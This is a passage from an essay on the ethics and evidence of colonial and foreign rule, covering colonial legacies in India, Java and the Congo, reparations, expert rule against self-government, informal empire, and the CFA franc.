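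Iyer thinks the princes had better incentives. They ruled for decades, whereas in 1936 two-thirds of British district officers had held their posts for less than a year. Britain could also depose a prince for misrule, and did so in 21 of the 71 states in the sample. The fear of losing the throne seems to have given princes a fairly good reason to govern decently, although Mill had argued that British protection left them with none. The states whose rulers Britain deposed were later no better off than the British districts. The princes taxed their subjects more heavily than the British did, so British taxes don't explain the difference, though Naoroji's complaint about the drain was partly about where Britain spent the money.

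Iyer and Weir (2025), in *The colonial legacy in India*, examined more recent data on the same public services and found that the gaps in middle schools, health centres and roads had closed by 2001 and remained closed in 2011. They attribute this to Indian programmes that aimed to bring basic services to every village. But they also found that, more than sixty years after independence, crop yields were still lower in places where the British had made landlords responsible for collecting land tax.

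These results are evidence against the idea that more British control meant better government. But they do not show what India would have been like without the British, as Iyer acknowledges. The princes ruled under British supervision, which may explain part of their success.

### Railways

Railways are the usual example of a colonial benefit. Dave Donaldson's 2018 study of British India used records of prices, harvests and trade to compare districts before and after the railway reached them. The railway lowered the cost of trade and raised a district's real income from farming by about 16 percent. There was no similar rise in districts where the government planned lines but never built them, which suggests that railways were not simply built where incomes were already growing.

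Donaldson's study is good evidence that railways helped Indian farmers, but weaker evidence that British rule did. It compares Indian districts with and without a railway, all in a country under British control. Japan was not under British rule, yet it opened its first railway in 1872 after borrowing money in London and hiring British engineers. A defender of empire would have to show that, without British rule, India could not have done the same or would have done it much later. That may be true, since a divided India might have struggled to borrow, but the railway study cannot establish it.

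### Sugar in Java and rubber in the Congo

From the 1830s to the 1870s, the Dutch forced peasants in Java to grow sugar cane for 94 factories. At the peak of this extraction, the colony supplied over a third of the Dutch government's revenue. Dell and Olken (2018), in *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy*, studied what happened to the places near the factories.

Each factory needed a river for power and several kilometres of cane fields around it, so each one limited where the next could go. Dell and Olken generated 1,000 other arrangements that would have worked equally well, and compared places near real factories with places near the imaginary ones. Households within a few kilometres of a real factory now consume about 10 percent more than those over ten kilometres away, after allowing for the small difference around imaginary factories. They are also better educated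 and less likely to farm. Dell and Olken then compared villages on either side of the boundaries of forced cultivation. The villages that had to grow cane have more schools today, though their people are not clearly richer.

The system was terrible for many of the people in it. *The Demographic Effects of Colonialism*, by de Zwart, Gallardo-Albarrán and Rijpma, uses records from 1834 to 1879 to compare death rates with the number of people the Dutch forced to work. Death rates rose with the amount of forced labour, probably because of hunger, dirty conditions on plantations and the spread of disease. Wageningen University & Research's *Forced labour in nineteenth century Java cost many lives* (2021) reports about 30 additional deaths for every 1,000 workers called up in 1840. De Zwart and colleagues estimate that if the Dutch had kept the system, mortality across Java would have been roughly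 10 to 30 percent higher by the late 1870s.

King Leopold's rule in the Congo seems to have left even later generations worse off. In a 2021 study, Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero compared people on either side of the borders of areas where Leopold let private companies collect rubber. Those inside now have less education, worse health and lower living standards. Part of the reason seems to be that the companies ruled through chiefs they backed. Village chiefs there are still more likely to inherit their position than to be elected. Leopold also ruled the areas outside, so the comparison probably understates the harm he did.

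Dell and Olken suggest why the two cases turned out so differently. Cane is heavy and spoils quickly, so the Dutch had to build factories, roads and railways in the countryside. Rubber only needed cutting and drying before export, so the companies built little that anyone could use later. On this account, Java's later gains were a by-product of what the Dutch built to make extraction profitable.

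Fenske and colleagues find a similarly mixed record elsewhere. Mission schools often raised education for generations, while campaigns against sleeping sickness in French Equatorial Africa did so much harm that people there still trust medicine less. Many colonial policies had no measurable lasting effect, and there may be more such policies than the literature suggests, because journals tend to prefer striking results.

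### If colonial rule did harm

The instrumental argument for colonial rule is that it gave people better lives than they would otherwise have had. Where colonial rule made their lives worse, as it did most clearly in the rubber concessions, the argument fails by its own standard, and critics can reject it without a theory of self-government.

Java is a harder case, because someone who adds up welfare across generations could weigh the gains of people alive now against the deaths of the 1840s. Those gains would justify the Dutch system only if nothing less deadly would have brought similar ones, and paying people to grow cane was an obvious alternative. Mill's defence of foreign rule does not cover the system either, since he required rulers to aim at the people's improvement as well as achieve it, and the Dutch aimed at revenue.

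By the same reasoning, a defender of foreign rule in Tavra would need to show more than that the Tavrans live longer than they would under a warlord. The foreign state could perhaps have sent doctors, judges and loans without taking over the government. If that would have worked as well, good results do not show that foreign rule was necessary.

### If some of it helped

Butt thinks that even if people alive today have gained overall from what colonisers did to their ancestors, this does not justify colonialism. The suffering of earlier generations may outweigh the gain, and only a very crude consequentialist would think a net gain enough by itself. If a stranger forces his way into your house, lives there for ten years and mends the roof, he may deserve less anger than if he had burned it down, but you still don't owe him the house.

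People who value governments only for their results may reject the analogy, because they think a good enough record gives a ruler the right to rule. They would still need a record of benefits to the people who lived under that ruler, which prosperity a century after the ruler left does not provide.

Benefits can affect how much blame individuals deserve. A doctor who spent thirty years treating malaria in a colony may deserve credit for it, even if the government that employed her had no right to be there. The Dutch deserve much less credit for the roads they built to carry sugar to the ports, because the benefit to later generations of Javanese was unintended.

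Whether colonial rule made people better off may also affect compensation. If former colonial powers owe money because past injustice has left living people worse off, evidence that it has left them better off weakens the claim. Butt doubts that the present should be compared, as it usually is, with a world in which colonisers and colonised never met. He suggests comparing it with one in which they dealt with each other extensively but always by consent. In that world, India would have had trade and railways without the conquest, much as Japan did. Britain might then owe a great deal even if Indians are richer than they would have been in isolation. Butt adds that an empire might count as one political community, in which case its subjects had a claim to a fair share of its wealth, which they did not receive at independence.

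Some claims for compensation do not depend on how the country as a whole has done. In 2013 Britain agreed to pay £19.9 million to 5,228 Kenyans over torture and other abuse during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s. It would have been absurd to deduct the value of Kenya's railways from that sum. Similarly, when a wrong also benefits its victim, American courts normally reduce damages only if the benefit went to the same interest that the wrong harmed. A road might reduce the damages owed for lost trade, but it could not reduce those owed for a beating.

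Comparing how later generations fared with how they would have fared without colonial rule also runs into what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Dutch rule changed where people in Java lived and whom they married, so hardly any Javanese alive today would exist if the Dutch had stayed away. Opponents of reparations use this to argue that colonial rule cannot have harmed living people. By the same reasoning, it cannot have made them richer than they would have been. A claim to unpaid wages avoids the problem, because a worker in 1840 was owed the money before his great-grandchildren were born, and they could inherit the claim.

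### Why descendants cannot consent for the dead

Suppose that by 2100 the Tavrans' grandchildren are twice as rich as they would have been under any other government, and are glad that the foreigners came. Their gratitude is good evidence about the results, but it does not mean that their grandparents consented. Consent is permission, so it has to come from the people whose permission is needed, while they can still refuse. The grandparents could not refuse, so they did not consent, even if their grandchildren later approve.

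A people lasts longer than any of its members, so a later generation can plausibly approve an arrangement that began before it and still continues. In Stilz's account of Hawaii, later support for the union could remove the case for undoing it. But that support bears on what should happen from then on. It does not justify what an earlier generation suffered, or make the overthrow of the monarchy in 1893 rightful. Descendants are also poor representatives of the dead here, because they receive the gains while their ancestors suffered the harm. A Javanese shopkeeper who is pleased with the road outside her shop is in no position to forgive the Dutch on behalf of someone who died growing cane.

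People today can decide that they want foreign help. Gilley quotes a young man in Kinshasa who asked when the Belgians were coming back. If most Congolese agreed with him, that would be a reason for their government to invite foreign officials under an arrangement it could end. The Solomon Islands did this in 2003, when its parliament passed a law admitting an Australian-led mission to restore order. Such arrangements are closer to Genoa's contract with its podestà than to colonialism, which is what Gilley wants to call them, because the parliament could also tell the Australians to leave.

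## Does a more competent ruler defeat the practical case for self-government?

Past colonial rule often failed the people under it, but a future foreign administration that governed better than local people could would threaten any argument for self-government based only on its results. The practical case for self-government relies on four mechanisms: local people know their own interests, rulers they can remove have a reason to serve them, a self-governing people notices and corrects its mistakes, and people learn to govern by governing. Foreign expertise could replace some of these much better than others.

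American Indian reservations offer unusually direct evidence because the same people have lived under both federal and tribal management. The federal Bureau of Indian Affairs ran the reservations' forests, schools and finances for about a century, and since 1975 Congress has let tribes take over many of these programmes. However, the United States still holds most of the land in trust and, as *Excessive Federal Bureaucracy* points out, sets conditions on its use.

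### Knowing what people need

In the 1930s, federal officials concluded that Navajo sheep and goats were destroying the soil, and made the Navajo give up about half their animals. *Native American Sovereignty and Natural Resource Management* describes this kind of trusteeship as a technocracy concerned with controlling nature. The officials had reason to worry about the soil, but the early cuts took similar shares from large and small herds, so rich owners gave up their weakest animals while poor families lost goats they needed for milk and meat.

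The officials could have learned this by asking. Foreign experts can replace a good deal of local knowledge by carrying out surveys and hiring local staff, but they can less easily replace people's judgements about what to give up. Soil scientists can predict how much more grass will grow if a family sells ten goats, but that prediction doesn't settle whether the sale is worthwhile for the family.

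Outsiders may also misjudge which institutions will work. *Reloading the Dice* (Cornell and Kalt 2003) reports research by the Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development into why some reservations do much better than others. In 1989 total unemployment was 21 percent among the White Mountain Apache and 73 percent among the Sioux of Pine Ridge. Both tribes had adopted constitutions based on a model from the federal government, which gave one chief executive a lot of power. Cornell and Kalt argue that this suited the Apache, who had a tradition of strong single leaders, but not the Sioux, who had divided power among several bodies. Two tribes are weak evidence, and the Apache also had valuable forests and a ski resort, which may explain some of the difference. More broadly, the Harvard Project finds that self-rule helps most where a tribe also has capable institutions, such as courts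 that politicians don't control.

### Having a reason to care

*Bureaucrats and Indians* (Krepps and Caves, 1992) found that as tribes took over their own forestry from federal managers, output per worker and the price of the logs both rose. The forests were the same, so the most likely explanation is that the new managers answered to the people who owned the trees, while a federal forester earned the same salary whether a tribe's logs sold well or badly. But the tribes chose whether to take over, and those that did may have been the best prepared.

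Later reports point the same way, though they come from people with a stake in the policy. Tribes run federal programmes under contracts worth billions of dollars a year. In *Facilitating Tribal Co-Management of Federal Public Lands*, Washburn (2022), who had earlier been the official in charge of Indian affairs, calls these contracts an enormous success. The Cow Creek Umpqua in Oregon replaced federal approval of each forestry project with their own plan, and a tribal manager told Tribal Business News in 2026 that the savings had covered the cost within the first year. The manager also said that projects now get more environmental review than before, from people who know the ground better.

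Expertise does not replace this mechanism, because it helps rulers achieve their own aims, whether or not those aims serve the people. A foreign state could pay its officials for good results in Tavra, but it would still decide which results to reward. Native rulers may also lack incentives to serve their people. Krasner, in *Building Democracy After Conflict*, observes that rulers who rely on foreign aid and raw material exports have little reason to bargain with their own people. The practical case therefore supports having rulers whom the people can remove, and many independent countries do not have such rulers.

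Outsiders can still help people hold their own rulers to account. In 1989 a special committee of the Senate Select Committee on Indian Affairs reported fraud and mismanagement throughout the institutions meant to serve American Indians. Its hearings also produced evidence that the Navajo chairman, Peter MacDonald, had taken kickbacks, and within weeks the Navajo council put him on leave. Federal investigators could make witnesses testify, but the Navajo decided what to do about their chairman. The committee recommended ending federal paternalism while keeping full federal support.

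### Noticing mistakes and correcting them

The United Nations mission that governed Kosovo after the war of 1999 housed displaced Roma families in camps near a lead works. In 2000 a report to the mission warned of lead poisoning there. The World Health Organization called for the families to leave in 2004, but some were still living on contaminated land in 2010. In 2016 a panel that the UN had set up found that the mission had violated the families' rights. The panel recommended compensation, which the UN did not pay.

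The UN had plenty of expertise, and its experts found the lead, but the families had no way to make the administration act. They could not vote it out, and it had immunity from the local courts. An elected Kosovan government might also have neglected them, since the Roma were a small and unpopular minority, so making a government act requires courts and a free press as well as elections.

A foreign ruler can provide courts that overrule its own officials. The United States managed money for hundreds of thousands of individual Indians and could not say how much it owed them. Gover's *An Indian Trust for the Twenty-First Century* traces the system's collapse to problems that emerged early in the twentieth century, and notes that its founders assumed Indians were incompetent. Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet tribe, sued in 1996, and in 2009 the government agreed to settle for $3.4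 billion. The courts helped, but only after most of a century. A foreign state in Tavra could do better with regular audits and independent judges, but it could also abolish both when they became inconvenient.

### Learning to govern by governing

This mechanism requires only that running a budget or a police force takes practice, which is a milder claim than Mill's view that people learn freedom by struggling for it. Expert rule undermines this mechanism more clearly than the others, because the better the foreigners do the work, the less reason anyone has to let a beginner try.

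*Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States* (Fearon and Laitin 2004) describes the mixtures of foreign and local government that grew up in Bosnia, Kosovo, East Timor and elsewhere after civil wars. Unlike most colonisers, the foreigners usually seek an international mandate and want to leave quickly. But local leaders whom foreign troops keep in power have reason not to build a capable state, because if they succeed, the troops might go home and their rivals might grow stronger. The foreigners may also be least skilled at building a working state, the task that would let them leave. According to Fearon and Laitin, they "lack any viable theory" of how to do it in such conditions.

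Bosnia provides evidence for both sides. In 1997 the governments overseeing the peace allowed a foreign official, the High Representative, to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. The next year he imposed common car number plates, which Bosnia's leaders had failed to agree on. The old plates had shown which side a driver came from, and once they were replaced, people became much more willing to cross former front lines. But politicians who expect a foreigner to impose an unpopular compromise have less reason to make one themselves. In June 2004 a later High Representative dismissed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials in a day, which gave voters no practice in removing a government themselves.

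Krasner (2004), in *The Hole in the Whole*, thinks that temporary administrations also fail because local leaders know the foreigners will leave. The leaders want to stay in power afterwards, and in Bosnia and Kosovo they tried to do so by keeping close to their own ethnic supporters. East Timor had a different problem. The UN handed over power in 2002 after less than three years. In 2006 a dispute within the new army led to fighting that drove about 150,000 people from their homes, and the government asked foreign troops to return. It is hard to tell whether the UN had left too early or had given the Timorese too little practice at governing.

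Fearon and Laitin suggest that the country gradually take over the cost of the foreign mission once the country has basic security. This would give local leaders a reason to build a state, because they would save money by making the mission unnecessary. Fearon and Laitin also want the foreigners to report to committees of the UN General Assembly, with investigators who could expose abuses. They cite a report that UN police officers in the Balkans were running a sex-slave ring in 2002, which shows why oversight is needed. But they admit that stricter oversight would make governments less willing to send anyone.

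Krasner proposes shared sovereignty, in which a country agrees to share authority over a particular institution with outsiders indefinitely. Sierra Leone, for example, agreed with the UN on a war crimes court in which the UN Secretary-General appointed the prosecutor and most of the judges. For oil revenue, Krasner suggests a trust abroad, with the country choosing half the directors and the World Bank choosing the other half. Shared sovereignty leaves most of government in local hands, so people get more practice at governing themselves than they would under a full outside administration. According to *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States*, the main difficulty is that such arrangements need the cooperation of the officials whose power they limit.

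### Outsiders whom a government invites

The best evidence for competent outsiders comes from the Solomon Islands. By 2003 militias were extorting money from the treasury and had infiltrated the police. The government invited an Australian-led mission of more than 2,000 people, whose police did not answer to the local force (Matanock 2014, *Governance Delegation Agreements*). In a survey just before the mission arrived, 94 percent supported it. Killings fell from 17.6 per 100,000 people in 2003 to 4.3 in 2004 and stayed low. Child mortality also began to fall.

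The fall in killings is less certain than it looks, because Matanock's figures come from the national statistics office up to 2003 and from the UN afterwards. But she believes the two sources are comparable, and other measures of order also improved.

Matanock argues that outsiders do better at complex tasks when they have full authority. In Papua New Guinea, Australian officials shared authority with local ones, and killings did not fall suddenly. In Guatemala, a UN commission could investigate crimes and prosecute them jointly with local prosecutors. It won convictions in 63.6 percent of those cases, while the usual rate for serious crimes was below 10 percent, but it had no clear effect on the murder rate. However, these countries differ in many other ways. For example, the Solomon Islands has fewer people than a medium-sized city, so 2,000 foreigners could do much more there.

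The foreigners had extensive power in the Solomon Islands, but parliament reviewed the mission every year and could end it by majority vote. The administration in Tavra is not subject to any such local power of removal. The drawback of that power is that corrupt politicians can use it to protect themselves. Guatemala's president, Jimmy Morales, ended the UN commission in 2019 after it had investigated him.

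Matanock doubted whether the improvement in the Solomon Islands would last once the foreigners left. They left in 2017, and when rioters burned parts of the capital in 2021, the government again asked Australia for police.

### From knowing best to having authority

Even if foreigners governed better in every respect, they would need a further argument to show that they may rule. Buchanan (2002) gives one in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, and he developed it in a book two years later. He argues that everyone has a duty to help ensure that all people have institutions to protect their basic rights, and that nobody has a right to resist coercion needed to make them fulfil this duty. So a government that protects basic rights by decent means may rule, provided it did not wrongly overthrow a legitimate one. Buchanan explicitly leaves open the possibility that a military occupier could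 qualify.

After Tavra's civil war, the foreign administration might well qualify under Buchanan's test. But the test sets a minimum, and a foreign state may not overthrow a government that meets it merely because the foreign state would govern better. Stilz notes that this would have given most precolonial governments little protection, since few were the kind of state that meets Buchanan's standard.

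Buchanan requires democratic procedures where a country has the institutions for them, because he thinks people are equals. He argues that letting only some of them make the laws therefore needs a justification, and that the quality of the laws is not enough. The administration's licence would therefore expire when Tavra could hold proper elections, even if the foreigners were still much better at governing.

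Raz's test, which asks whether people would act better on their own reasons by obeying, seems more favourable to experts. It could give a foreign engineer's rules for safe bridges authority over Tavrans, except those who know more about bridges than the engineer does. *The Service Conception* sets out Raz's further condition that acting on the right reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself. Building codes probably meet this condition, but the choice of a national language, or of whether to have a king, may not. The test also compares a ruler with each person's own judgement rather than with other rulers. A decent Tavran government could therefore pass it too, and the foreigners' passing it would be no reason to replace that government with them.

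In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the American philosopher David Estlund rejects the inference from expertise to authority, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" We follow a doctor's advice because the doctor knows more, but the doctor is allowed to operate mainly because we have consented. Estlund thinks a government's claim to rule must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, though it does not need everyone's consent. Reasonable views exclude those of racists and fanatics but include many that are mistaken. If one religion is true, its priests might be experts on how to live, but they would still have no right to rule people who reasonably doubt it.

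The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), replied that "because I know best" is a better reason to rule than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy is right. Estlund answers the first point by saying that democracy does not rest on numbers alone. A coin toss would be just as fair as an election, and we prefer elections partly because they tend to produce better decisions. A jury's verdict binds us for a similar reason, even when it is wrong.

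Caplan's second point is harder to answer, because much depends on which doubts count as reasonable. The Tavrans' doubt is easy to defend, since many colonisers have claimed to know best and the Tavrans have no independent way to check whether this one does. Thirty years of excellent clinics would make it less reasonable to doubt the foreigners' medicine, but would not show that the foreigners were experts on how Tavra should treat its minority or remember its war. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, argues that political decisions often concern questions so complex that nobody has reliable enough expertise.

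### An outsider with much better AI

The foreign state's advantage might come from AI systems that forecast harvests, epidemics and the effects of new laws far better than anyone in Tavra can. Such systems could find mistakes much sooner, which would be a large gain. They could also replace more local knowledge than human experts can, for example by predicting from people's journeys where they would want a new clinic. But predicting a choice doesn't give the foreign state the right to make it. Even if a system correctly predicted whom a woman would marry, the decision would still be hers.

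Better prediction does not make rulers care about the people they govern, and might make them care less. Even rulers whom nobody can vote out usually have to worry about revolt. If they could forecast unrest accurately, they could make the smallest concession that would prevent it, or arrest the organisers first. Forecasts also would not give Tavrans practice in governing, and officials who always followed forecasts might get worse at deciding without them.

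The foreign state could share its better forecasts with an elected Tavran government and so provide their benefits without ruling. Taking command would do better only when the Tavrans would have rejected good advice. If they reject it because they care more about fishing villages than about a bigger harbour, they have made no mistake that a forecast could correct. They might also reject it out of distrust, and in a fast epidemic many people could die as a result. But a Tavran parliament could prepare for this by giving a health agency emergency powers that parliament could later revoke.

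There is a serious objection to relying on advice. Krasner finds no systematic evidence that helping governments with money and training makes a decisive difference. When Chad began to develop its oil with World Bank support, it passed a law reserving much of the revenue for social programmes and accepted an international group that could only advise. The government had good advice, but it wanted the money for other things, including its army. It weakened the law in 2006, and the Bank withdrew two years later. In the Solomon Islands, everyone already knew that militias were robbing the treasury, and the mission helped because it brought police whom the militias could not intimidate. Where the problem is force or corruption, a country may have reason to invite outsiders with real powers, but better forecasts add little to that reason.

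*Authority and Expertise* raises a further problem for rule by experts. Their authority is supposed to make up for people's unreliability, so it fails if obeying them brings back similar problems. Tavrans who cannot tell a good forecast from a bad one also cannot tell whether an order follows the forecast or the foreign state's interests. They would be safer with advice, because they could try it in one district, compare it with another system's and stop following it. But if Tavra had only one supplier and nobody who could check its work, ministers might end up following every recommendation, and the foreign state could decide much of Tavra's policy without holding any office there.

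## Control without annexation: informal empire and neocolonialism

In the nineteenth century, Britain had great power over countries it never annexed. Historians call this informal empire, which means lasting control over a formally independent country through trade, finance or pressure. They have disagreed since the 1950s about how much of Britain's power amounted to control.

### Britain's preference for informal control

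In *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), the historians Gallagher and Robinson argued that British governments followed a single policy of "extending control informally if possible and formally if necessary". They were disputing the usual account, in which the British lost interest in empire in the middle of the nineteenth century, when they believed in free trade, and regained it in the 1880s. They pointed out that Britain took New Zealand, Natal, the Punjab and Hong Kong between 1841 and 1851, when it was supposedly indifferent. They thought that historians who counted only colonies were judging an iceberg by the part above the water.

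The most common tool was a free-trade treaty with a weaker state. After the British navy carried the Portuguese royal family to Brazil, out of Napoleon's reach, Britain obtained a treaty in 1810 that was meant to be perpetual and under which British goods paid lower duties there than Portugal's own. Once such trade had grown, Britain seldom needed force, because the local people who profited from it used their own influence to protect it. A landowner who sold beef to London, for example, would oppose a tariff war with Britain because it threatened his sales.

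When informal control broke down, Britain sometimes took over. By the 1870s foreign loans had ruined Egypt's finances, and Britain and France began to supervise them. This helped provoke a revolt, and in 1882 Britain invaded, intending to restore a friendly government and leave, but it stayed for decades. Egypt kept its own ruler and ministers, but in 1884 the British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, made clear that ministers who rejected British advice on important matters would have to leave office.

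Gallagher and Robinson conclude that formal and informal empire differ only in degree. Egypt is evidence for their view, since it is hard to see what annexation would have added there. But the United States also borrowed heavily from Britain and sold it cotton, and American manufacturers still won tariffs against British goods over the objections of the cotton states. A country can therefore trade and borrow on a huge scale without coming under foreign control, so historians need more than the presence of British money to show that Britain controlled a place.

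### Whether Britain controlled Argentina

Historians have argued most about Argentina. In the 1840s its ruler, General Juan Manuel de Rosas, was uncooperative, and British intervention failed to change his policy. Fighting also closed the River Plate to trade. Gallagher and Robinson attribute his fall in 1852 to the pull of British trade. This explanation has some support, because the provincial governor who defeated him wanted the rivers open to his province's exports, but Brazilian troops also helped the governor.

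The historian D. C. M. Platt showed that British influence before the 1860s was much weaker than earlier historians had claimed. Thompson (1992), in *Informal Empire?*, went further and denied that Britain controlled Argentina even after 1870, when British investment there grew enormously. British firms faced competition, including from American companies that entered the meat industry in 1907. Landowners who favoured exports were pursuing their own interests, and both countries gained. Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, quotes Thompson's verdict that Britain's informal empire in Argentina was "in essence a myth" and his later concession that the idea was still worth debating.

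Hopkins (1994), in *Informal Empire in Argentina*, replies that Thompson looked for the wrong kind of power. He borrows the political economist Susan Strange's distinction between relational power, which is the ability to get one's way in a particular negotiation, and structural power, which is the ability to set the rules and the range of choices within which countries negotiate. Argentina often did well in negotiations with Britain. But it could borrow on the scale it needed only in London, so London's bankers largely decided what a country had to do to count as creditworthy.

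In 1890 Argentina could not pay its foreign debts, and the crisis nearly destroyed Barings, the London bank that had lent it the most. Argentina sought money in the United States in 1892 but found none. It cut spending, sold state railways to mainly British companies, and resumed full interest payments in 1897, a year early. Argentina depended on Britain far more than Britain depended on Argentina. In 1913 Britain accounted for about 28 percent of Argentina's foreign trade, but Argentina for less than 5 percent of Britain's. People in Buenos Aires feared that Britain might intervene over the debts, but as Hopkins remarks, nobody in London worried that Argentina would discipline the bankers.

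This is good evidence that Argentina depended on London far more than the reverse, but weaker evidence that anyone in London governed Argentina. A bank that refuses to lend more to a customer in default is protecting its money, and it would treat other bankrupt borrowers similarly. Hopkins thinks Britain eroded Argentina's control over its finances, which he calls informal imperialism. To call the result an empire, he says, historians would have to show something similar for other parts of sovereignty, such as law, defence, foreign policy and education.

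### Independence in name

By 1965 most of Africa was independent, but Kwame Nkrumah thought much of this independence was empty. His *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism* (1965) describes states that have "all the outward trappings of international sovereignty" while outsiders direct their economies and so their policies. In extreme cases the outsiders station troops in the country, but more often they use money. They may pay part of the government's running costs, place their own civil servants where they can dictate policy, or control foreign exchange through a banking system they have imposed. The outsiders can be a state other than the former coloniser, or private companies. Nkrumah thought that the United States had replaced France in South Vietnam, and that international financial companies controlled the Congo.

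Nkrumah accepted foreign capital as long as the country's own government decided where the money should go. He thought an investor might even earn more in a country free of neocolonial control. His biggest project, a dam on the Volta, shows how hard it is to judge whether an investment meets this condition. To finance the dam, Ghana needed a large customer for the electricity, and in 1962 it promised an American-owned aluminium smelter cheap power for thirty years. The smelter then imported its raw material instead of using Ghana's bauxite. The dam was part of Ghana's own plan, so it meets Nkrumah's condition, but the terms look much like those he complained of elsewhere.

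Kwame Nkrumah called neocolonialism the worst form of imperialism because it gives the outsider "power without responsibility", whereas a colonial government, he argued, at least had to explain itself to people at home. "Worst" is hard to accept given Leopold's Congo, but the point about responsibility is a good one. When a finance minister cuts food subsidies because a foreign lender insists, voters blame the minister, and the lender never has to face them.

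Nkrumah also noticed that even a very dependent state may be able to change masters. In 1956, when the United States withdrew its offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan dam, Egypt turned to the Soviet Union. A country with two possible lenders loses less by refusing either one.

### Dependency theory and East Asia

Nkrumah also held that neocolonialism keeps poor countries poor. Dependency theorists, many of them Latin American, developed this claim into a general account of the world economy. Poor countries export raw materials and import manufactured goods. The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued that the prices of raw materials tend to fall relative to those of manufactures, so poor countries have to export more and more to buy the same machines. Andre Gunder Frank, who wrote the most influential version of the theory, argued that rich countries had grown by draining wealth from poor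 ones, with the help of local elites who took a share. If he was right, a poor country should loosen its ties with the rich ones and build its own industry.

South Korea and Taiwan did very well by exporting to rich countries. South Korea's exports grew from about $55 million in 1962 to over $100 billion in 1995, with many going to the United States and Japan, and a country that had been about as poor as Ghana became rich. This refutes the claim that trade with rich countries keeps poor ones poor. Defenders of that claim can rightly point out that the South Korean government controlled the banks, restricted foreign ownership and protected its new industries, and that the United States helped it for Cold War reasons. But in saying so, they concede that a poor country can grow rich through such trade if it keeps enough control over the terms.

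South Korea's success does not show that it was free of outside control. An American general had operational command of its armed forces, even in peacetime, until 1994. Hopkins separates the question of whether a country has become dependent on outsiders from whether this helps or harms its economy. Neither poverty nor growth is enough to show whether outsiders control a country.

### How the CFA franc works

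Fourteen African countries use currencies called the CFA franc, eight in West Africa and six in Central Africa. France introduced the CFA franc in 1945, when it ruled most of these countries. The eight West African countries share a central bank in Dakar, which exchanges CFA francs for euros at a fixed rate of 655.957 to one.

A central bank can keep such a promise only while it has euros to sell. If the bank in Dakar runs short, the French Treasury guarantees to lend it as many as it needs. Clifford Chance's *Reform of the CFA Franc in West Africa* (2020) explains that, in return, the central bank used to deposit half of its foreign reserves with the French Treasury. It also had to meet conditions, including a minimum reserve cover of 20 percent, meant to keep it from drawing on the guarantee too freely. French representatives also sat on its governing bodies.

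The fixed rate matters most when export prices fall. If cocoa becomes cheaper, Ghana can let its currency lose value, so each dollar of cocoa brings in more Ghanaian money. Côte d'Ivoire cannot do this alone. When cocoa prices collapsed in the late 1980s, the exchange rate with the French franc had not changed since 1948, and Côte d'Ivoire halved the price it paid its farmers.

No member could therefore devalue by itself, print money to cover its deficits or set interest rates to suit its own economy. Under its existing agreement with France, the union could not link its currency to a mix of euros, dollars and yuan, as a critic in Africanews' *Reform of West Africa CFA analysts speak on risks and benefits* (2019) proposed. Until the reform, it also could not decide where to keep half of its reserves.

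*WAEMU at a Crossroads?* (Cabrillac, Guillaumont and colleagues, 2025), which the French state helped to fund, argues that people wrongly blame France for most of these limits. Any country that fixes its exchange rate, as Denmark does, gives up some control over interest rates, and any country that joins a monetary union, as Germany did, shares its decisions with the other members. This argument is right about interest rates and devaluation, but it does not explain the deposits or the French seats, which came from the bargain with France.

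They add that only the member governments can change the exchange rate. The one time they changed it shows how little control this rule may give them. Several African presidents opposed a devaluation in the early 1990s. In 1993 France announced that it would stop giving financial aid to governments that had no agreement with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which wanted the currency devalued. In January 1994 the members halved its value. The decision was legally theirs, and many economists thought it was overdue, but France had made any other decision extremely expensive.

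In return, members have had much more stable money than their neighbours. Inflation in Ghana passed 50 percent in 2022, while it stayed far lower in the CFA countries, and the CFA franc has held its value through several coups. Cabrillac and colleagues report that, from 1964 to 2017, growth in the franc zone was no worse than in African countries with other systems. The IMF puts growth in the West African union at 6.6 percent in 2025, with reserves worth 7.8 months of imports in early 2026. Some of this is due to high gold and cocoa prices rather than the currency.

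### What the reform changed

In December 2019 France and the West African members signed a new agreement. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Franc Zone* (2025), the members would rename the currency the eco, the central bank would no longer have to deposit reserves in Paris, France would give up its seats, and the two sides would set up new ways to monitor risks. The fixed rate and the guarantee remained, and France may again appoint a voting member to the monetary policy committee during a crisis.

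The reform did not cover Central Africa or the Comoros, which has a separate currency. France still holds one of the seven seats on the board of the Central African central bank and names four of the eight board members at the Comorian one. The West African currency still has its old name. The wider regional bloc, ECOWAS, also plans to call its own future currency the eco, and allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026) reports that its leaders have reaffirmed a 2027 launch for countries that meet the economic criteria. Ndiaye, an economist in Dakar, thinks the conditions are far from met (*De l'UEMOA à l'Eco*, 2026).

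The French Foreign Ministry says that every country is free to leave the CFA franc, and several have, with very different consequences. Guinea issued its own currency in 1960, and a French intelligence officer, Maurice Robert, later described how his service flooded the country with forged notes. Madagascar and Mauritania left in 1973 without anything similar. Mali left in 1962 and came back in 1984. Today the main danger is economic. Cabrillac and colleagues warn that a badly managed exit could bring repeated devaluations and high inflation, though they think careful preparation would reduce the risk. *The CFA Franc needs a voluntary exit mechanism* (Barry, 2025) calls for the union to create an orderly way out.

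The military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger expelled French troops but still use the CFA franc. It is hard to tell from outside whether they find it useful, are afraid to leave it, or both.

### When influence becomes rule

Every country's choices depend partly on what others do, so a test for foreign rule has to exclude ordinary influence. Four questions help:

- How many of the country's important decisions does the outsider affect?
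- Can the outsider direct those decisions, or only make some choices more expensive?
- What would it cost the country to refuse?
- Do those who direct the decisions answer to the people who live with the results?

An outsider rules a country to the extent that it can direct many important decisions and refusing would do the country too much harm. An elected government at home also directs many decisions, and disobeying it has serious consequences, but citizens can remove it. This answerability separates self-government from domination.

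Egypt after 1884 was under foreign rule by this test. British officials, who answered to London, could direct almost any important decision, and a minister who refused lost his post. Argentina in the 1890s was not under foreign rule, because Argentines chose which taxes to raise and which railways to sell, although the bankers strongly influenced the budget and the country would have lost most of its credit by refusing them. Argentine ministers answered to other Argentines, though only to a few, since elections were often fraudulent.

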